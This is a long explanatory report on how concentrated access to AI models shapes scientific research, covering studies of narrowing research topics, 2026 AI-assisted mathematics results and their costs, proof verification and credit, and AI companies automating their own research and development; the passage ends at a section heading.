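Small budgets are less useful for studying the largest models. Some abilities and faults appear only in very large models, and an improvement that works in a small model may disappear in a large one. A researcher who can't afford the large trial has to persuade a company to run it, and the company learns the result first.

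Testing someone else's model can take few resources if the owner allows it. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face recognition systems made more mistakes with darker-skinned women, using only a set of photographs and access to the systems. Finding the cause of such a fault usually takes more, such as the training data or a second model built differently for comparison. Thompson told Eastwood that one way to audit a company's model for fairness is to build a comparison model, which takes resources. More processors would help with that, but they cannot replace what developers withhold. In 2025, developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models.

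## The range of topics researchers study when they use AI

Academics lost the most ground in the machine learning topics that needed the most computing power. Scientists in other fields now use AI too, and it may influence what they choose to study. A few companies could narrow research by deciding which problems their models work on. Research could also narrow because AI tools suit some problems better than others, no matter who owns them. Wider access to models would help reduce the companies' influence, but it might do little to stop researchers from favoring the problems that suit the tools.

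### AI in the natural sciences

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods rather than use them. They trained a language model to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts, which identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. On an expert-labelled sample, the model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed papers and false alarms. It cannot detect AI use that the title and abstract don't reveal.

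Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. AI users still had more papers and citations when compared with scientists whose early careers were similar, though more ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI.

To measure research breadth, Hao and colleagues used software that turns each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found their average position, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper, which they call the knowledge extent. For example, four papers at positions 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a line have an average position of 4 and a knowledge extent of 6. After 1,000 such draws for each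 group, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. The extent was also smaller for AI papers in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Knowledge extent depends heavily on the most unusual paper in each sample, so Hao and colleagues also calculated entropy, which reflects all the papers and is highest when they are spread evenly across topics. A hundred papers split equally among four topics have an entropy of 2 bits. If 85 of them are on one topic and 5 are on each of the others, the entropy is about 0.85 bits. AI papers also had lower entropy.

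Hao and colleagues also measured how often papers that cite the same earlier work cite each other. Five such papers form ten pairs, so if three pairs contain a citation, the rate is 30%. This rate was 22% lower for papers that built on AI research. They conclude that researchers gather around popular results without taking much notice of one another, and sometimes duplicate each other's work.

Hao and colleagues also write that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63%, but their comparison doesn't support a claim that strong. They compared equal numbers of AI papers and other papers, not science with and without AI. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so science as a whole may not have narrowed. Papers that share any one method, such as electron microscopy, might also cover less ground than papers in general. And abstracts that all mention neural networks may look more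 alike than the research they describe. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish a causal link between AI use and scientific impact.

Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, reached a similar result with a simpler measure. They sorted 227 million works in 46 fields by research method and calculated the share of each method group's works that fell into its five most common topics. In most fields, this share was about 20 percentage points higher for works that used AI, for example 50% instead of 30%. Part of this gap may come from the classification, because OpenAlex, the database behind the study, has topics such as "AI in cancer detection", which AI papers naturally fall into.

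A narrow body of research can still contain many unusual papers. If 50 laboratories each apply the same new model to a different kind of tissue scan, each paper may combine ideas that nobody has combined before, even though the 50 papers will look much alike. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, studied over a million publications and found that those using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, defined as novelty combined with later citations.

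### Computer science since 2017

In computer science, AI is a subject of research as well as a tool. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million papers in the field from 1990 to 2025. They selected the ten most distinctive words in each abstract, then counted how many papers shared each word each year. They summarised the counts with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the words are equally common and approaches 1 if a few words account for nearly all the uses.

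The Gini coefficient is 0.25 if four words appear in 10, 20, 30 and 40 papers, and 0.33 if they appear in 7, 17, 29 and 47. In the actual data, it stayed close to 0.26 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and reached 0.33 within eight years. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% in the same period.

For each year, Lu and colleagues also assigned each author to AI, systems or theory, based on what they mostly published. Of 918,862 changes of subject, 54% were moves into AI. AI gained more people than it lost in every year, though the 54% is less striking given that there were only three categories and AI was already a large one.

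To follow ideas over time, Lu and colleagues treated each noun as an idea. A noun counts as new in the first year that at least 10 papers use it, if at least 10 use it again the next year. It counts as dead after three years below that standard. If 4 papers use a word in 2013, 12 in 2014 and 30 in 2015, the idea dates from 2014. The share of new ideas rose after AlexNet and again after the transformer, but later declined each time. Each breakthrough also raised the number of ideas the field could keep in use, but the number actually in use then fell below this ceiling, by more after the transformer than after AlexNet. They argue that a very successful method uses up the variety from which its successor would have to come.

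The evidence that the declines are getting steeper is weak. Lu and colleagues fitted a separate curve with six adjustable numbers to each period, but the years from 2012 to 2017 provide at most six annual counts, so the curve could fit almost any path. Noun counts can also change when researchers use new words for the same ideas. The study also cannot separate the effect of the transformer from other changes at the time, such as the faster movement of young academics to large companies.

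Because companies employ so many computer scientists, Lu and colleagues repeated the count in structural biology, the study of the shapes of molecules such as proteins. New ideas there rose and fell with cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging frozen molecules that came from academic instrument builders rather than one company. A smaller rise followed AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein structures. Researchers evidently crowd around a successful method even when no company controls it. Cryo-electron microscopy also isn't an AI method, so the same cycle may follow any powerful new technique.

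### Close and distant combinations of ideas

These studies mostly cover papers written when AI did a small part of the work. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) uses an economic model to examine what firms would choose to research as AI takes over more of the work. In the model, a new idea combines two old ones, as when Edison combined his electric lamp with the idea of a gas distribution network. Each firm chooses how different the two ideas should be. Combining more distant ideas succeeds less often but earns more when it works, and a successful firm has a monopoly until a competitor replaces its product.

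A monopoly with a yearly profit of Π is worth Π/(r + H), where r is the discount rate, which reduces the value of later profits, and H is the replacement rate, the average number of times a year that some competitor succeeds. A firm multiplies this value by its chance of success. Automation raises that chance, especially for distant combinations, but it also raises H because competitors have the same tools. H is higher after a distant combination because such a combination opens up more opportunities and so attracts more competitors.

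The following table uses invented numbers to show how the better choice can change twice. The close combination earns $10 million a year, the distant one earns $25 million, and r is 5%.

| Automation | Yearly chance of success (close, distant) | Replacement rate (close, distant) | Expected return per year of trying (close, distant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20%, 6% | 0.03, 0.09 | $25.0m, $10.7m |
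| Medium | 30%, 27% | 0.05, 0.15 | $30.0m, $33.8m |
| High | 40%, 37% | 0.45, 1.35 | $8.0m, $6.6m |

At medium automation, AI has made distant combinations nearly as likely to succeed as close ones, so their higher profit makes them the better choice. At high automation, competitors replace products so quickly that the higher profit no longer makes up for the shorter monopoly.

In Bazzichi and colleagues' main simulation, firms choose more distant combinations until AI does about 80% of research tasks, then return to closer ones. With different settings, they turn back at about 25%, but knowledge growth keeps speeding up until AI does about 70% of tasks, because firms make smaller discoveries more often. These percentages depend on numbers the researchers chose, so they are not forecasts. If distant discoveries attracted no more competitors than close ones, firms would not return to closer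 combinations. Bazzichi and colleagues also describe models by Joshua Gans that show the opposite pattern: modest AI favours incremental work, and only very capable AI leads scientists to more novel research.

The model takes the price of AI as given, so it can't show what happens when a few suppliers decide who gets the best AI systems. It does suggest that competition can make each firm's research more cautious. A monopoly can apparently broaden research at one laboratory while narrowing it across the industry. AT&T's monopoly let Bell Labs study subjects far from telephones, but the industry's research became broader after the company was broken up.

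### Many funders and many teams

Independent funders give unusual ideas more chances. Suppose a good but odd proposal has a 10% chance of convincing any one funder. With ten funders who judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If all ten rely on the same adviser or AI model, the chance could fall to 10%.

Lu and colleagues simulated a similar problem in peer review. Five of 100 researchers write ten times as many papers as each of the others. If everyone is equally available to review, these five make up 5% of the reviewer pool. In the version that ties reviewing most closely to submissions, their combined weight in the choice of reviewers averages about a third, before reviewers are matched to papers by topic. Accepted papers then cluster around the five researchers' interests. Lu and colleagues offer the simulation only as an illustration, and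 it assumes reviewers care much more about their own taste than about quality.

Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, makes a historical case for decentralised innovation. He argues that central planners can spread a technology people already understand, but nobody can plan for one whose best use is still unknown. The Soviet Union had talented scientists and built its own version of Silicon Valley at Zelenograd, near Moscow. Officials controlled the work there, while engineers in California moved between start-ups trying different things. Japanese companies were excellent at refining products but slow to move into software. Countries differ in too many ways for such comparisons to prove the point. Frey also describes an AI market dominated by Microsoft and OpenAI. By March 2026 four developers were almost level, though four companies are still very few if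 they choose most of the research problems.

Team size may matter as well as the number of teams. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) used data on more than 50 million teams in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, which *Nature* published in 2019. They found that small teams more often introduced new problems and ideas, while large teams developed existing ones. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) summarizes the study as also finding that small teams drew on older and less popular work.

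The study relies on a disruption index, which checks whether later papers cite a paper without also citing its sources:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its sources, B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources, and R is the number that cite at least one of its sources but not the paper. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 2, the index is 0.4, which suggests that the paper has partly replaced earlier work.

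Huang and Xie (2026) object in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that large teams cite more sources. A longer reference list makes it more likely that a later paper cites one of the same sources, which raises B and R and lowers the index. When Huang and Xie randomly removed references until large and small teams had lists of similar length, small teams scored lower than large ones. Large teams also scored higher on an alternative index, which compares a paper with one source at a time and averages the results.

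Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied within the month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, which shows that the alternative index can mislead too. The index rates a Nobel-winning paper from 1995 as disruptive, although the paper extended a result that another group had just published. Among papers with equally long reference lists, they found that teams were more likely than single authors to produce work that builds strongly on earlier research. But that doesn't show that small teams produce more disruptive work, so the original claim remains in doubt.

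The case for many teams doesn't depend on this dispute. A thousand researchers can pursue 200 projects in teams of five, but only 20 in teams of 50. But more teams don't guarantee more variety. In Hao and colleagues' data, teams that used AI had 1.33 fewer members on average, yet their papers covered a narrower range of topics.

### Possible causes of narrowing

If only a few companies own the best models, they decide which problems those models are used on. A company can try many problems, as OpenAI did when it tried 4,000 in mathematics, but one organisation still judges what is worth trying. The studies of published papers give little sign that this has narrowed research so far. The most common AI methods in Hao and colleagues' data include support vector machines and principal component analysis, older techniques that run on an ordinary computer. Research using AI already had a narrower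 focus in the decades when such methods dominated, so ownership of frontier models can't have caused it. But companies keep much of their research unpublished, and these studies would miss any narrowing there.

Researchers who ask the same model for ideas may get similar answers, even if each answer is better than what they would have thought of alone. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI made individual short stories more creative but the collection less varied. That result may not carry over to science. Ding and colleagues cite more relevant evidence from the US National Institutes of Health, where grant proposals written with AI were more likely to win funding but less distinct from earlier research. An open-weight model could have the same effect if everyone used it.

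**AI works best where data or automatic checks exist.** Hao and colleagues found that the amount of available data influenced which topics attracted AI, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding priority made almost no difference. They expect AI research to neglect questions with little data, such as how natural phenomena began. Automatic checks probably also attract AI to a topic. A program that tests code or verifies a proof lets a model make thousands of attempts and discard the failures, which is impossible if every attempt needs a year of fieldwork.

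The availability of data has the best support of the three explanations, at least for the natural sciences.

### Cheap attempts at neglected problems

AI could also broaden research by making it easier to study problems that few people care about. Hill and Stein (2026) found in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that after AlphaFold appeared, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15–40% relative to proteins that already had one. Lu and colleagues found that AlphaFold revived many nearly dormant ideas in structural biology, though it produced fewer new ones. Hill and Stein report that early drug development has not yet followed, so easier access to information may change what scientists study sooner than what companies invest in.

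Research can become more concentrated while covering more topics. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers on 20 topics, five on each. Cheap AI then adds 200 papers, 190 on the most popular topic and one on each of ten new topics. The Gini coefficient rises sharply, but the field now covers 30 topics and has abandoned none. Whether this counts as narrowing depends on whether the 190 papers took people or money away from other work, which none of these studies measured.

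### Evidence that would separate the causes

Releasing an internal model would be a good test of whether its owner's choices had narrowed research. If they had, we would expect outsiders to use the model on problems the owner had ignored. If outsiders crowd into the same topics instead, the cause is more likely to be the model itself or the available data.

An experimenter could test the effect of sharing a model by giving some groups of researchers the same model and other groups a mixture of models, then comparing how varied their proposals are. If the mixture makes no difference, either the models are too similar or the researchers are converging for another reason.

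Researchers could test the remaining explanation by studying what happens when a neglected topic gains a new dataset or automatic checker while the models and their owners stay the same. Hill and Stein's study comes closest to this test, because AlphaFold supplied structural information for proteins that had none. But AlphaFold was also a new model, so its effect combines better data with better tools.

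The test of ownership requires more than published papers. Researchers would also need to know which problems the company tried without success and which it never tried, and usually only the company has those records.

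## Mathematics in 2026: amateurs with subscriptions and companies with unreleased models

Mathematics is the clearest test of whether discovery moves to the owners of AI models. A proof needs no laboratory, and mathematicians publish lists of the problems they most want solved, so anyone with a good enough model can try. In April 2026, a young man with a ChatGPT subscription and no advanced training obtained a proof that specialists had missed. By November, the most famous results were coming from models available only to their developers and a few people the developers had chosen.

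### A proof from a subscription

Liam Price was 23 when he gave an open problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, a model OpenAI offered to its Pro subscribers. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, he used a single prompt on an idle Monday afternoon and got what looked like a solution.

It was problem 1196 on a website that collects the questions of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of them. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. The set {2, 3, 5} qualifies, but {2, 3, 6} doesn't, because 2 divides 6. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(n log n) for every number n in it, which comes to about 1.15 for {2, 3, 5}. He guessed that the highest possible score falls toward 1 as the numbers in the set get larger. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had proved a related conjecture in his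 doctoral thesis, but got stuck on this one.

Price knew none of this history. He sent the answer to Kevin Barreto, a second-year undergraduate at Cambridge, who realised it was important and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened it. Tao explained that everyone who had worked on the problem had started with the same standard steps. The model instead used a formula well known in related parts of mathematics.

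Price spent almost nothing to take part. He and Barreto started trying Erdős problems with a free version of ChatGPT, and an AI researcher later gave them Pro subscriptions. The experts' time was probably the scarce resource.

### From May to November

On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Within days, mathematicians outside the company used related techniques to solve other important problems, and within weeks they improved substantially on the original result.

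In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that compute a point's new coordinates from its old ones by addition and multiplication. One such map takes (x, y) to (x + y², y), and subtracting y² from the first coordinate undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if a map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map of this kind undoes it. Anyone can check a counterexample by calculating the map's determinant and confirming that it sends two different points to the same place. Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this one is extremely quick to verify, but a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

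Other individuals also announced results. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge lists two from late July: Dmitry Rybin's disproof of the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and Philip Marathon's disproof of the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture.

On August 1, OpenAI published ten results from Astra, then an internal model. They included new limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space and the first proof that there are non-sofic groups, which are infinite groups that finite permutations cannot approximate. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, describes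 a heated dispute over how much of this solution came from human mathematicians.

OpenAI made its largest release on October 6, with 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had tried about 4,000, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). OpenAI described 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, *On mass-produced math*, 2026).

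The most important October result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. Ignoring smaller factors, the hypothesis says that the number of primes below x differs from a simple formula by at most x^(1/2). OpenAI's model proved a limit of x^(7/8). Nobody had previously proved such a limit with an exponent below 1. For x = 10²⁴, the model's limit is 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the full hypothesis.

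Alpöge, working with internal Claude models, settled the full hypothesis on November 20, 45 days later. He had spent months guiding the models, but wrote that near the end "Claude far outpaced me" (statement quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

A small start-up, Physical Superintelligence, also got to use an unreleased Anthropic model. The Quantum Insider (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that the company's research system, running this model, proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in early November, on the third day of a run. The theorem concerns yes-or-no questions about a body of data. On most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer them with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

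| Month | Result | Who used the model | Model | Could outsiders use it then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Erdős problem 1196 | Liam Price, an amateur | GPT-5.4 Pro | Yes, by subscription |
| May | Unit distance conjecture disproved | OpenAI | Internal model | No |
| July | Jacobian conjecture disproved | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Claude Fable | Apparently; customers had it by early August |
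| August | Ten results | OpenAI | Astra | No, but they could by mid-October |
| September | Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI | Internal model | No |
| October | 372 problems, many solved only in part | OpenAI | Internal model | No |
| November | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Physical Superintelligence | Non-public Anthropic model | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| November | Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Internal Claude models | No |

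The table favours companies somewhat, because a company's announcement attracts more attention than an amateur's post. It also leaves out many smaller results people obtained with public models. But among the best-known results, only Price's clearly came from someone with no connection to the model's developer and no special access.

### How much faster mathematicians' problems are falling

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the six months to early December. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a year was four. The recent pace is therefore at least 70 times the earlier average. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, against a quarter of human results over the past decade, so the models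 were not just good at finding exceptions. The count doesn't separate company employees from outsiders.

The acceleration was much harder to see in the summer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *How much has discovery accelerated?* in August. The note compares three kinds of discovery:

- **Software vulnerabilities** had risen sharply. People reported 39 in the encryption library OpenSSL by early August, compared with six in all of 2025. But databases of vulnerabilities that attackers had actually exploited grew much more slowly.
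- **Mathematics** had probably accelerated. Across several well-known lists of open problems, AI had helped to solve three in 2026. These were the Jacobian conjecture, half of a problem about sofic groups, and a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, which Price solved with GPT-5.4 Pro.
- **Optimisation**, such as faster algorithms and better data compression, showed no clear change.

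Later results have made much of the mathematical part out of date. METR counted six Millennium Prize Problems as open, and two have since been solved. It also saw no acceleration in work on the matrix multiplication exponent, which describes how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size. The six improvements since 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to 2.371339. According to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released in November shows that the exponent is exactly 2.25. That drop is about 50 times as large as the six earlier improvements combined.

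METR's caution about baselines still applies, even to the Erdős problems. The website for these problems changed 111 of them from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, but Quanta Magazine points out that people had solved some of them years earlier. The number of new papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things, roughly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July. METR doesn't treat that as a measure of discovery, since many papers can contain few new ideas.

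The boldest forecast METR quotes has not come true. In August, the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki predicted that AI would solve about 99% of current problems by the end of 2026. In late November, the website Left to Solve alone listed 57,410 problems that were still open.

### What a result costs

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the compute for an average October result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues value this, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI also had to pay for the failures, and it tried about 4,000 problems to get 372 results, or almost 11 per result. If a failure cost as much as a success, each result cost about $1,100 to $10,800.

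| Assumption | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Counting successful attempts only | $100 | $1,000 |
| Failures cost as much as successes | $1,100 | $10,800 |
| The same, counting only the 63% fully solved | $1,700 | $17,100 |
| Failures cost twice as much as successes | $2,100 | $20,500 |

The last row may be the most realistic, because a model can stop early if it finds a proof but keeps going if it doesn't. None of the rows includes the staff who chose the problems and prepared the papers.

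August's results look similar, though the number of failures is less certain. OpenAI said that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of tokens (the fragments of text that developers bill for) at the prices of its public model Sol, or about $200 per solution. The company has not published how many problems it tried. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) repeats a rumour that it tried about 500, which would mean a success rate of 2% and a cost of about $10,000 per solution. A writer at Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1–5%.

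Even the high estimates are small by the standards of a few years ago. In March 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, who had studied the role of compute in machine learning, bet the mathematician Daniel Litt that within five years AI would be able to write number theory papers good enough for a top journal, for at most $100,000 each. Litt conceded in August 2026, before any such paper existed, because he thought it was only a matter of time.

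Trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, if failures cost as much as successes. A mathematics department would struggle to pay the higher sum, but a research foundation could easily afford it. Training a comparable model would cost far more, since the most expensive final training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Access to the model or the cost of running it

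These prices suggest that outsiders missed the October results because OpenAI wasn't selling access to the model, not because running it was expensive. A professor could have found $1,000 for an attempt at a favourite problem.

Henry Yuen's experience supports this explanation. He had spent years studying quantum parallel repetition, which concerns how quickly two quantum players' chance of winning falls when they must win many copies of a game at once. In 2016 he proved that it falls at a slow rate, and he always meant to return to prove a much faster one. In July 2026 he tried GPT-5.5 on the problem and made little progress. A few weeks later, OpenAI published Astra's proof, which started from his paper.

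But outsiders could have obtained some of the other August results with public models. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* by thezvi describes how Alpöge gave the ten problems to Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five within 24 hours. Fable and Sol also proved in their ordinary chat interfaces that non-sofic groups exist. OpenAI had not run Sol on the same problems with the same budget, so nobody knows how much of the August success was due to Astra.

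Knowing which problems a model can solve saves a lot of money, though. If 2% of attempts succeed, finding one solvable problem takes 50 attempts on average. Alpöge could skip nearly all of those failures because OpenAI had just published a list of problems that a model could solve. He also works for the company that makes Fable and may have had a better setup than an ordinary subscriber. His experiment shows that access to the newest model matters less than the August announcement suggested, but not that an amateur could have produced OpenAI's list.

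Running cost matters more for the most famous results. OpenAI said its partial result on the Riemann hypothesis did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of compute. Alpöge's full proof is 17 million lines of code. At ten tokens a line and the token prices implied by Leech and colleagues' estimates, writing it out once would cost $8,500 to $17,000. Months of failed ideas and rewriting must have cost many times more.

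Expertise mattered too. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that contrasts Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's single prompts. An amateur with the same internal models might not have known where to steer them. But METR quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier result on the problem, in which Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it and left the mathematical choices to the model.

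The argument that access to the models was the main barrier works well for most of the 372 October results. But for the Riemann hypothesis, an outsider would also have needed a large compute budget and probably a good deal of number theory.

### Checking and understanding the proofs

Outsiders can check many of these proofs without access to the model that produced them. Of the October results, 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, though he says he understood none of them.

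Volunteers checked the Riemann proof in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

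Experts still have to check results that lack a complete Lean proof, and one result can depend on another. For example, OpenAI's October release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

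Understanding a proof takes much longer than checking it. Written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he released only the code. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said. The code teaches mathematicians very little, but they can now safely use the theorem, so De Toffoli and Duede go too far when they argue that something nobody can understand or share shouldn't count as a proof.

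Mathematicians made faster progress with OpenAI's 199-page partial result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked through it within two weeks. This work requires years of training but no special access to a model, so trained mathematicians are still the scarce input here.

### When only the first proof gets the credit

Nobody can own a theorem, and the companies published their proofs, so other mathematicians could use them at once. But a mathematician who solves a problem after someone else loses the credit, which academics need for jobs and grants. Alpöge got little credit for his five solutions to the August problems because OpenAI had already published solutions.

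The access lag for Astra was at most 11 weeks. OpenAI announced Astra's results on August 1, and *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (Anderson, 2026), posted on October 18, lists it among the models that anyone can ask to solve an open problem. That is enough time to try every well-known problem. If each attempt takes three hours, 4,000 attempts take 12,000 hours, which 100 copies of a model running in parallel would finish in five days. Shortening the lag from three months to one would therefore do little to help outsiders solve these problems first.

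OpenAI's model failed on more than 90% of the problems it tried, and outsiders can attempt those once they have an equally good model. But by then the easiest problems will have been solved, and the developers may have a better internal model. Competition between developers does not help outsiders much either. Anthropic's full proof of the Riemann hypothesis superseded OpenAI's partial result in less than seven weeks, but both came from internal models.

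Outsiders have a better chance with problems that are not on any list. Anderson, a professor at Ohio State University, warns that a published list is "a bullseye painted on your field". Mathematicians who want credit for a solution may start to keep their best questions to themselves, which would make it harder for everyone, including amateurs, to find good problems.

The developer also chose what to work on. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) thinks this is a poor objection to new mathematics, though he wants mathematicians to press AI companies to behave better. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to release the results. It has also promised to pay for workshops and conferences to help people understand the results,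 and said it was working to release the model.

A flood of first proofs could leave nobody with a reason to explain them. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) recalls announcing his best theorem on a conference slide and never writing up the proof. He hoped a younger colleague would write it up, but by claiming the result he had removed the incentive. OpenAI has now claimed hundreds of results at once. Tao proposes giving less credit for being first and more for explaining a result and finding its best proof. A lag of a few months would then matter much less.

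Students at the California Institute of Technology tried something similar in August, when they asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits for a contest in which 100 teams would use AI to solve open problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, they expected a counteroffer of about $50,000, but Anthropic agreed to the full amount and OpenAI pledged to match it. That would have given each team $20,000, enough for two to 18 results at the October rates if the teams had an equally good model.

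About 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against the contest. They feared that it would produce a mass of worthless papers and that AI companies would take credit for the students' work. OpenAI then dropped its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part ways. XTX Markets, a trading firm, and a non-profit led by Tao provided money and practical help. The contestants will now look for new proofs of old results, starting from proofs that are long and hard to understand, including one from 1963 that runs to more than 250 pages. Because others already have the credit for proving these theorems first, a team with an older model loses nothing by coming to them late.

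## AI companies automating their own research

Anyone can use the proofs that AI companies published in 2026. The companies publish far less of the research that improves their own models, since competitors could use that too. In this research, one firm owns the compute, makes the invention and uses it. The factories that Eric von Hippel studied could similarly profit from a better machine by keeping it secret. But a better AI model can also help to invent the next one, which a factory's new machine rarely did.

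### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, September 2026). Anthropic's own models rated the work, so the estimate depends on how accurately Claude judges its own output. Claude's share of the progress could be higher or lower, because the tasks it led may have mattered more or less than the average task.

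According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The share for September was over 90%, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing.

The amount of code written has grown so fast that it is a poor measure of productivity. The typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing's figure for the third quarter is over 45 times. Anthropic said that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

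OpenAI instead measures how long its agents work. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. An agent may achieve more or less in a day than a person does. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

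OpenAI's spending gives a better idea of what an outsider would need. The median researcher used more than $600 of compute a day on agents, and those in the top tenth each used more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that is more than $150,000 and $1.75 million per researcher, respectively. A university group of ten would need more than $1.5 million a year to match the median, before paying for any experiments.

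People still choose the problems at both companies. OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher, which would need much less direction, by March 2028.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64%. But Anthropic chose only moments when the researcher had made a bad decision, so the result doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers in general.

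### The feedback loop

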